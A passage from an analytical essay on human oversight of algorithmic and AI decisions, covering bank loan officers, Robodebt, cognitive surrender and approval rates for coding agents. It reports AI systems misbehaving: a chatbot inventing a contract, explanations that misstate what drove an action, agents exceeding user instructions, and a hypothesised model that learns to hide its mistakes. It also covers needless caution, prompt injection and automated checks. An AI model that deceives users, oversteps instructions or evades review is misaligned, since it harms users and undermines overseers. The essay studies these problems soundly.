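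The routes can also combine. If an officer stops reading files during a rush and never starts again, the workload explains only the refusals he made during the rush.

In all four cases, the bank can compensate the applicant before anyone decides who is accountable, because it runs the process, benefits from it and can absorb the cost much more easily than she or the officer can.

### Moral crumple zones

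In practice, blame often falls on the person closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission later described systemic problems, but wrote that the accident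 would have been minor "except for human failures".

The operators at Three Mile Island exercised judgement, but their instruments misled them. A loan officer who clicks automatically would be even easier to blame, because he can't say that he considered the evidence and got it wrong.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to its software and manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and that the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. She expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. A wrongly refused loan rarely makes the news, so it is more likely that nobody takes the blame.

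In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying her, and it first warned the human driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at her phone. She faced all the criminal liability, while Uber settled with members of the victim's family. She might have seen the pedestrian if she had been watching the road, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had asked her to watch a car that required no action from her for 19 minutes, and had disabled the car's original automatic braking.

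Elish's cases show how blame can fall on an operator, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. Experimental results are mixed. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary accidents in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, people blamed the machine less. This supports Elish, because in her cases both the operator and the system usually contributed to the accident.

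Following a system's advice can also protect a person from blame. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care. When it recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable if she accepted the advice. When it recommended non-standard care, they were no less inclined to hold her liable if she rejected the advice and gave standard care instead.

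Accepting the AI's advice therefore seems to have made up for giving an unusual treatment. The experiment didn't vary whether the doctor had thought about the advice, so it can't show how people would judge a doctor who accepted it automatically. But if bank managers react like these participants, a loan officer who wants to avoid blame has a reason to follow the score.

### Liability that follows agency

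Wagner criticises what he calls binary liability, the assumption that either the human or the machine must be at fault. When people and machines both shape a decision, this assumption lets an organisation blame the human and avoid scrutiny of its system. He describes border police officers who are personally liable for searches that an algorithm suggests, but finds no framework for holding the algorithm's developers liable.

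He proposes that liability should follow agency, so that the more control people have over a decision, the more liability they accept for it. He gives the example of content moderators. According to the reports he cites, low-paid workers in the Philippines handled thousands of items a day for Facebook, with only a few seconds for each. One algorithm selected the items they saw, and another checked their answers for consistency. It would be unreasonable to hold such a worker as liable for a wrong decision as an editor who had an afternoon to consider it.

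Wagner's seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation help to show how much agency a person has. Most concern the person's situation, but the last also covers whether the person regularly changes decisions. If liability depended on how much control people actually exercise, an officer could reduce his liability by not reading files. Liability should therefore depend on how much control he could reasonably have exercised, given his time, information and freedom to disagree.

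Wagner also suggests that machines are partly responsible for decisions. That is a useful reminder to investigate the system, but a machine can't compensate anyone, so its share of the liability has to fall on a person or organisation.

Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, would shift liability to the people who design, test and manage AI systems. She argues that companies can use a human in the loop to shield themselves from liability, for example by requiring customers to supervise products they can't understand. If a product then injures a customer, the company can say that the customer was partly at fault. A customer who suffered $100,000 of harm and was found 10 per cent at fault would normally receive $90,000 in American states that divide liability by percentage. In the minority of states where any fault by the injured person defeats the claim, the customer would receive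 nothing.

Aviation separates punishment from learning what went wrong. Wagner points to a 2014 EU regulation that calls for a "just culture", in which organisations don't punish front-line staff for actions and decisions that fit their experience and training. The organisations still don't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

In a bank with a just culture, an officer could admit that he had stopped reading files, and the bank could find out whether his colleagues had done the same. If it punished him for a habit that most people with his training and workload would develop, the others would probably keep quiet. It could still punish an officer who falsely recorded that he had read the files. But a just culture governs only whom the bank punishes, so the bank would still owe the applicant an explanation and compensation.

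### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) asks how to design systems so that responsibility doesn't disappear. It starts with autonomous weapons, adapts Fischer and Ravizza's idea that responsible action must respond to reasons, and proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of its environment. The bank presumably wants to lend to people who can repay, so the applicant's true card limit is a relevant fact. If neither the score nor the officer responds to that limit, the process fails the condition even though an officer is present. Software that flagged missing limits for correction would come closer to meeting it.

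The tracing condition requires that people can trace an outcome to at least one person who helped design or operate the system. That person must understand what the system can do and that they are responsible for its effects. The officer knows that he doesn't read the files, but only the modeller knows how the model handles missing limits, and the modeller doesn't know that the officer skips the files. If nobody at the bank knows both facts, the process fails this condition too, even though every refusal has an officer's name on it.

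The bank can apply this condition before anything goes wrong, whereas tracing blame back to a past choice happens afterwards. It could meet the condition by appointing a manager who must know how the model handles missing data and how officers use the score, and who has the power to change both. This wouldn't guarantee a fair decision, but the applicant would have someone who could answer for it.

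### Does clear responsibility come at the cost of explainability?

Chiodo and colleagues claim that a trade-off between clear responsibility and explainability is unavoidable. When a machine does all the work and a person makes one choice at the end, the person's contribution is easy to see, but they may be relying on a score they can't explain. When a person and a machine exchange many questions and answers, the person understands more of the process and has more influence on it. But each answer affects later questions, so it is harder to tell who caused a mistake.

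This argument uses "explainability" to mean both the person's understanding of the machine's steps, which the exchange improves, and an investigator's ability to work out later how the person's answers affected the result, which the exchange reduces. An investigator needs that ability to decide who was responsible, so the exchange also makes responsibility less clear. The trade-off is between giving people more influence and being able to reconstruct how they used it.

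Good records can reduce this problem. Suppose the bank's software asks the officer for the missing limit, and he enters $2,000 when the card statement says $10,000. If the software recorded his answer, an investigator could rerun the case with the right figure. If the score rises above 640, the officer's mistake changed the outcome. In this case, the recorded answer makes responsibility clearer than a single click on "refuse" would.

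Rerunning a case works less well in a long exchange. If the officer answered 20 yes/no questions, an investigator could change each answer in turn with 20 reruns. But a changed answer might trigger a new question, and nobody knows how the officer would have answered it. A trade-off is likely, but not inevitable, in long exchanges with many branches.

The single click can also make responsibility look clearer than it is. It shows who acted last, but not whether he had time to read the file or whether his manager would have let him approve.

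Courts can sometimes decide who pays without knowing who caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues draw a comparison with British workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Doctors couldn't tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, made each employer liable for a share of the damages in proportion to the worker's exposure there. The same year, Parliament allowed workers with mesothelioma to recover the full amount from any one of the liable employers.

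Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts might take a similar approach when people and AI systems cause harm together. The judges could use time spent at each employer as a rough measure of risk, but there is no obvious equivalent for an officer and a model. Parliament's solution would suit the loan applicant better, because she could claim full compensation from the bank, which could then recover a share from the credit agency.

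### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied much less on people. Previously, welfare staff investigated differences between the income people had declared and the income the tax office had recorded, and could ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, software sent recipients a request to explain the difference. If they couldn't, it spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt. Staff no longer had to investigate a case before the scheme raised a debt.

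Averaging can create a debt from honest declarations. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Her annual income is $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The software treats her as having earned $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

The New Daily (2024) reports that the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, many of whom the government had falsely accused of owing money. Several suicides were linked to the scheme. In 2020 the government agreed to pay A$1.8 billion in repayments and compensation to settle a class action, so taxpayers paid for the harm long before anyone had established who was to blame.

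The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme looked for accountability among the people who devised, approved and defended it. The preface to its report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), criticises how little interest there was in whether the scheme was legal, and describes dishonesty and collusion to conceal that it had no legal basis. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, public servants devised the scheme, but Commissioner Catherine Holmes blamed the government for a culture in which public servants felt pressure to save money and crack down on welfare recipients. She also criticised several ministers who had overseen the scheme.

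A sealed chapter of Holmes's report also recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023). The Conversation quotes her finding that there appeared to be elements of "misfeasance in public office", a civil wrong involving the deliberate misuse of official power. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Commission called for the organisations and individuals that develop, deploy or operate AI systems to be accountable.

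The consequences so far have been limited. According to SBS, a later investigation found that two former department heads and ten other public servants had breached the code of conduct. The national anti-corruption commission found serious corrupt conduct by two public servants, but Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* describes criminal prosecutions as unlikely.

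Investigators may have looked higher up partly because there was no officer at the last step to blame, but Robodebt also harmed hundreds of thousands of people, and a new government had promised an inquiry during its election campaign. A bank that wrongly refuses a few dozen customers is unlikely to face a Royal Commission. If one of them complains, the bank will find an officer's name beside the refusal and may look no further.

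## Acting on the outputs of AI assistants and agents

Suppose the bank gives its loan officers an AI assistant that answers in ordinary language. When the woman with the misreported card limit applies, her officer now sees a paragraph as well as her score of 612. The paragraph recommends refusing her because she uses 95 per cent of her available credit. Below it are a polite letter and a button marked "approve and send".

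The paragraph gives him a better chance of finding the mistake, because he might wonder what her credit limit is. It also makes checking easier to skip, because the thinking seems to be done already. But the 95 per cent comes from the same faulty record as the score, so it adds no evidence for refusing her. The stated reason may also not be what produced the recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which AI systems gave reasons that didn't reflect what had driven their actions.

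A credit score has one purpose, so a loan officer can compare a few hundred scores with the files and learn how far to trust the next one. People may ask an AI assistant about a loan, a rash and a tenancy agreement on the same afternoon. If its answer about the rash is good, they still have little evidence that its answer about the tenancy agreement will be. They may also miss a wrong answer because it can be as well written as a right one.

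*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in the Chinese province of Guangdong who spent months discussing his poems with a chatbot. Its messages offered him a publishing contract with a 100,000 yuan advance and gave him a place in his town to meet an agent and sign it. He prepared carefully for the meeting, but the chatbot had invented both the meeting and the contract. He later printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

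The guard probably thought hard about the offer, but if everything he knew about the contract came from the chatbot, he had nothing to check its messages against. Ji argues that AI can preserve the outward signs of choice while weakening a person's ability to choose.

An AI agent can also carry out what it proposes. It works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's payment system, and may stop to ask for approval. A clerk who types in a payment by hand might notice an extra zero, but a clerk approving a form the agent has filled in can send the money with one click, without checking the amount.

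### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, where people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about the whole. A loan officer is offloading if he has an assistant add up an applicant's debts, but surrendering if he asks it whether to lend to her and does whatever it recommends.

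Shaw and Nave tested people on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, while 238 others could consult a chatbot next to each puzzle. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They adopted 92.7 per cent of the right answers it gave them and 79.8 per cent of the wrong ones.

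People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They were also about 12 points more confident in their answers on a 100-point scale, and getting more wrong answers from the chatbot didn't significantly reduce their confidence.

The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the tempting one, so many of those who "followed" it would have given that answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure, although it includes puzzles on which people didn't consult the chatbot. If having the chatbot available didn't affect accuracy on those puzzles, accuracy on the rest fell by about 27 percentage points.

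Following a chatbot on such puzzles may be sensible, since people had no reason to expect that someone had set it up to fail. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not always irrational. Their third experiment, with 450 people, helps test this explanation. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent for the other participants, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. They were better at telling good advice from bad, but still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

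The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Outside a laboratory, people often get neither. The guard in Guangdong found out that the chatbot was wrong only when nobody came to meet him.

In the second experiment, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced accuracy, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that it made people worse at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers in the first experiment, but scores didn't predict how often people followed the chatbot in the second.

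Shaw and Nave treat AI as a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both work, reports their view that this third system influences today's decisions as much as the other two. Their experiments don't establish this, but they do show that a chatbot strongly influences answers to short puzzles. Like the experiments on automation bias, they don't show how many people weighed the answer they were given before adopting it.

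A survey of 319 knowledge workers fits the same pattern. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Lee and colleagues, collected 936 examples of their AI use. The workers reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more when they were more confident in their own. They also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to checking it and fitting it to the task. These self-reports don't show that using AI caused anyone to think less, since people may have trusted AI most with easy tasks that needed little thought.

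### Messages sent as written

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar behaviour in real conversations. The researchers, some of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The behaviours they looked for included users handing over decisions or actions that depended on their own values, such as whether to leave a partner or what to write to one.

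In the most common pattern of this kind, Claude wrote complete scripts. Some users asked what to say at every stage of a romance, and Claude gave them the exact wording, including emojis, with instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending. They replied "perfect" or "I'll send this", and came back for the next message.

Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations were severe cases, in which people handed over many decisions in different areas of life. The researchers also looked for signs that people had acted against their own values, such as regret after sending a message that Claude had drafted. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Such signs appeared in 0.018 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations, or roughly 270.

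The true number is probably higher, because this method finds regret only if the person returns to the same conversation and expresses it. However, the classification is also imprecise. More than 95 per cent of the AI's severity ratings came within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but many may still have differed by one level.

The transcripts also can't show how carefully people read what they sent. Someone who replies "perfect" may have compared the draft with what they wanted to say, or may have read only the first line. Sharma and colleagues are concerned about whether people end up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. They don't consider deference harmful in itself, and point out that people who have GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars are no worse off in this sense.

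In separate data from users who had sent feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got a higher share of positive ratings than average. A company that judged its assistant by such ratings could therefore make the problem worse.

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for such harm, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Programmers may still leave some output unchecked, but their main risk is different because an agent may run the code as well as write it.

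### Approving what an agent does

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, reads and edits files and runs commands on a computer. In its manual mode, it shows the user a command and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. In its "bypass" mode, it runs commands without asking, and the user finds out what it did only afterwards, when some commands can no longer be undone.

Suppose a programmer tells the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning versions of the code on her own machine, and the agent prepares a command that would also delete her colleagues' shared versions. She can stop the command if she reads it. If she approves it out of habit, it deletes the same files as it would have in bypass mode, but the record now includes her approval.

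Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97 per cent.

Many people also set the agent to stop asking for approval. According to the later Anthropic article, 62 per cent of users had at some point used bypass mode or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from an Anthropic study that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom. The difference may reflect growing trust, but The Greek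 Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, points out that the product asks about every action by default, so people who always wanted fewer prompts may just have taken a while to change the settings.

An approval rate of 97 per cent, like a low override rate, doesn't show that people have stopped reading the commands, because most of them may be harmless. The rate also covers only the commands that the user still has to approve. A programmer who lets all routine commands run automatically and approves 97 per cent of the rest may be less careful than one who approves 97 per cent of all commands.

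OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows how little an approval rate reveals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex users previously had to choose between answering frequent approval requests and giving the agent full access. OpenAI then added a mode in which a separate AI agent reviews actions that cross set boundaries. Sessions in this mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often. The reviewing agent approves around 99 per cent of the actions it reviews, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users, yet OpenAI offers it as a safeguard.

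Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That seems likely, because a plan describes the agent's proposed actions in terms that matter to the user. But people can also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, so the rates don't measure attention directly.

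### A thousand dangerous commands

Anthropic also measured the catch rate with seeded errors. It had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect, but the testers didn't know that. They rejected the command 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

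Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the person and the automated check had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, six more than the check stopped by itself, so the person's approval adds almost nothing for commands like these.

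The testers rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, although people who saw more prompts may have differed in other ways, such as by working faster.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Anthropic makes the product and has an interest in showing that it can run safely with fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most programmers. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes can be subtler. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check missed 17 per cent. In most of those, it detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

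Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and may choose manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions that could seriously affect live systems.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken one can't affect the result. A person who reads an explanation such as "this is safe because you approved it earlier" can be misled by it.

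Outsiders can also hide instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. The user may approve the resulting action without seeing the hidden text. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The developer Simon Willison says he would "love to believe" that Anthropic has solved the problem for its users, but he had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents in 2026.

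### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, argues that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Users have their own work to do while they supervise, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than they can review, so they get used to approving them. The agent also does the work that would have maintained their skills, which makes them less able to recognise its mistakes.

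The paper builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge pointed out that the better a machine handles ordinary cases, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over in the hardest ones. For example, a programmer who hasn't written a database command for a year may have to decide in seconds whether one is safe to run.

The paper adds that weak oversight could change the agent. Suppose a company trains its next model on users' approvals. A tired user approves confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training rewards them, and the new model writes summaries that are even easier to approve without thinking. In the bank's version of this loop, a new model learned from the officers' uncorrected mistakes. Here the model could also learn to present its work in ways that make people miss its mistakes.

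The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others. Anthropic's test supports the claim that people pay less attention as the prompts mount up. But a tired person may recover after a break, whereas losing a skill takes longer. The evidence for skill loss comes largely from people who used AI to help with a task. Shaw and Nave cite research suggesting that doctors who repeatedly rely on AI during endoscopies can become worse at diagnosis without it. A similar loss among people who supervise agents is therefore plausible but not established. The paper itself presents the training loop as a potential problem.

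The paper also answers several objections. One is that people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but a search engine only returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to approve. Better explanations may help, but people need attention to use them, and a fluent explanation can make them trust a mistake. Some expect better training to make oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human ratings can't fix the problem if tired people give the ratings.

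Anthropic's results suggest a stronger reply, which is that people are indeed bad at this job and so shouldn't have it. If an automated check catches 89 per cent of dangerous commands and adding a person catches almost no more, a company can ask people only about the few decisions that need their attention, rather than about every command. The paper partly supports this, since it also recommends letting machines check whatever doesn't require judgement.

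This reply seems right for routine commands, on current evidence. But the check tests whether a command is dangerous or goes beyond the user's instructions, and an agent can complete a task badly without running such a command. For example, an agent could refuse a loan because of a misreported card limit without deleting anything or going beyond the bank's instructions.

Automated checks don't remove the problem Bainbridge described. Claude Code returns to manual approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to make decisions just when something unusual is happening, after a long period of not making any.

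### One approval in a long chain

An agent may make dozens of choices before a person sees anything. Suppose the bank's agent collects an applicant's records, discards her card statement as a duplicate, estimates her risk and drafts a refusal. The officer reads the draft carefully, corrects an error and approves it. He has exercised judgement about the letter, but the refusal resulted from the agent's earlier choice to discard the card statement.

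The UK's ICO addressed this in a call for evidence on AI agents, open from 8 October to 20 November 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to apply the rules on automated decisions to the whole workflow. A person's input at one point in a chain of machine decisions does not necessarily count as meaningful human involvement. The officer's input might therefore not be enough, even though he read the letter carefully and did not just click.

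The ICO wants people involved at "critical moments", and wants organisations to be able to reconstruct what happened if an agent behaves unexpectedly. A record of each step would let the bank find where the agent discarded the statement. The ICO also suggests giving each agent a registered owner and a set purpose. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* quotes an earlier ICO report, which states that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data.

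The ICO accepts that extra notifications and approval steps would inconvenience users, but thinks they may be necessary to keep people informed about what an agent is doing with their data. This suggestion could conflict with the evidence on fatigue, because if users click through these as well, they will be no better informed. The ICO plans to use the responses in future guidance and a statutory code of practice, so its position may change.

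### When nobody is likely to check

Developers know that many people will follow an assistant's output without examining it, and can design the output for those people. A general warning that AI can make mistakes is the same on every answer, so people soon learn to ignore it. A specific warning would help the officer more, such as "The record contains no credit limit, so the 95 per cent figure uses her highest past balance." He could read it in a few seconds, and it would give him something to look up.

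The assistant can also separate facts from inferences and recommendations. "Her recorded balance is $1,900" is a fact about the file, "she is under financial strain" is an inference, and "refuse the loan" is a recommendation that depends on how much risk the bank accepts. All three can seem equally certain when they appear in one fluent paragraph. Ji asks for something similar in life decisions and calls it "existential honesty". An assistant may be able to estimate someone's chance of getting a job, but the estimate doesn't settle whether they will value the life that comes with it.

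Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to express no more and no less confidence than it has, and to help people reason for themselves. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working without constant interruptions, for example by making its choices easy to see and reverse. But the constitution says that stopping to ask is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

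The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec take a similar approach. Under the Spec, models should express uncertainty, especially when it should affect what the user does, and be more careful when a mistake would have serious consequences. Agents should keep side effects small and check with the user before taking steps that are hard to reverse. Both documents set out aims that the companies' models may not always meet.

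Such caution can become paternalistic. An adult who asks for a break-up message may know what she wants to say but be bad at writing. An assistant that first questions her about her feelings treats her as unable to run her own life. Anthropic's constitution lists needless caveats, lectures and condescension among the ways Claude can fail. It also allows reliance that people would endorse if they thought about it, such as when someone asks for a piece of code without wanting to learn how to write it.

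Caution also inconveniences users who don't need it. Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,500 conversations. Even if the true rate is ten times higher, an assistant that asked every user to reconsider would interrupt about 550 people for each one it might help. It would make more sense to ask only in some situations, such as when a user is about to send the tenth scripted message in a row to a former partner. Telling users that a draft contains a claim they never made is easier to justify, because it informs them and leaves the choice to them.

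An agent that asks for approval more often can make each request less useful. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, five of them irreversible and one of those five disastrous. If it asks about all 100, the user may be catching only 5 per cent of dangerous actions by the time the disastrous one comes up, going by Anthropic's test, whereas the rate might stay near 17 per cent if it asks about only the five. The user would still approve the disastrous action about five times in six, so it would be safer if the agent could make the action reversible, for example by moving files to an archive before deleting anything.

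## Restoring judgement, prescribing the response or removing the person

A bank that discovers its officers click "refuse" on every score under 640 has three ways to make its description of that step match what happens. It can restore judgement by changing the job so that officers weigh each file. It can prescribe the response by ordering officers to refuse every score under 640 and taking responsibility for that rule. Or it can remove the person and let software send the refusals, with the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions.

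### Restoring judgement

An officer can improve on the score only if she can detect its errors and has the time, information and authority to correct them. She can detect the misreported card limit because the file contains a card statement. If the credit bureau had confused the applicant with someone of the same name, and nothing in the file showed this, she could read the file for an hour without finding the mistake.

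Restoring judgement is expensive, and careful people can still make the results worse by reversing correct outputs. It also gets harder as the system improves. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask the same people to check the predictions. Similarly, Harvard Business School's AI Institute infers from Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters that the joint performance of people and AI may not improve in step with the AI's accuracy.

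### Judging before seeing the score

An officer who sees a score of 612 before reading the file may then read it looking for reasons to refuse. The bank could hide the score until she has recorded her own view.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this remedy along with two related ones. In an online experiment, they showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI made suggestions, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to identify the main source of carbohydrates. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to choose before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click to request it.

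When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose to remove the same wrong ingredient as the AI 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people using the other three designs combined. People who saw the suggestion at once picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent under the other designs and 49 per cent for people who had no AI on the same meals.

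Across all the meals, people using the three designs picked the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for those who saw the suggestion at once and 42 per cent for those without AI. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse under the three designs, at about 67 per cent against 72 for those who saw the suggestion at once. They seem to have rejected more bad suggestions, but also more good ones. The three designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a simple delay.

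A later trial with clinicians found no overall benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in testing, but set it to be right in 90 per cent of the first ten cases, then 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent.

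Participants' final answers were right 81 per cent of the time in the first block, less often than if they had always followed the AI. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right whenever they rejected the AI's recommendation. They did so 58 per cent of the time overall, with a rate of 65 per cent among those who saw the recommendation first and 52 per cent among those who made their own judgement first.

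The people who judged first did use their own judgement, and their unaided answers did not get significantly worse as the AI failed. Some of them must therefore have replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that they doubted themselves before doubting a system with such a good reported record. Only six of the 48 said afterwards they had noticed the AI getting worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

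The gap in the last block is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people, the AI always deteriorated in the same order, and in that block the researchers also paired each sound with the wrong picture. But the trial is a reason not to assume that judging first will help.

The kind of error may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. In the meal experiment, the overlooked ingredient was visible on the plate. People are probably less sure of a faint murmur, and so more willing to give up their own judgement. A card statement showing a limit of $10,000 is more like the visible ingredient, so judging first might work better for the loan officer than it did for the clinicians.

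Barot describes a different arrangement, in which a person and a system decide separately, so the person cannot defer to the system. A third party settles any disagreement, ideally without knowing which answer came from the machine. If the officer disagrees with the score in 3 per cent of cases, the third party sees only 300 cases in 10,000. But the officer still has to judge all 10,000, so this arrangement is realistic only for decisions that justify the extra work.

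### Explanations

A bank might hope that officers will spot more errors if the system gives its reasons. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. In the study, 228 people, 72 of them experts, screened 48 real entries to a health competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some also saw its written reasons.

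The reasons made no significant difference where the criterion was a matter of fact. Where it was a matter of opinion, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. This was true of both experts and non-experts.

Following the AI more often would improve decisions if its advice were good enough. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the same experiment, reports that both groups with AI made better decisions than people alone, but that the written reasons added no further improvement. A trade press article, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), quotes a less favourable version, in which only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. According to Wright, the reasons led screeners to reject more entries that an expert panel would have kept.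 The panel's view is only a stand-in for the right answer, since nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed.

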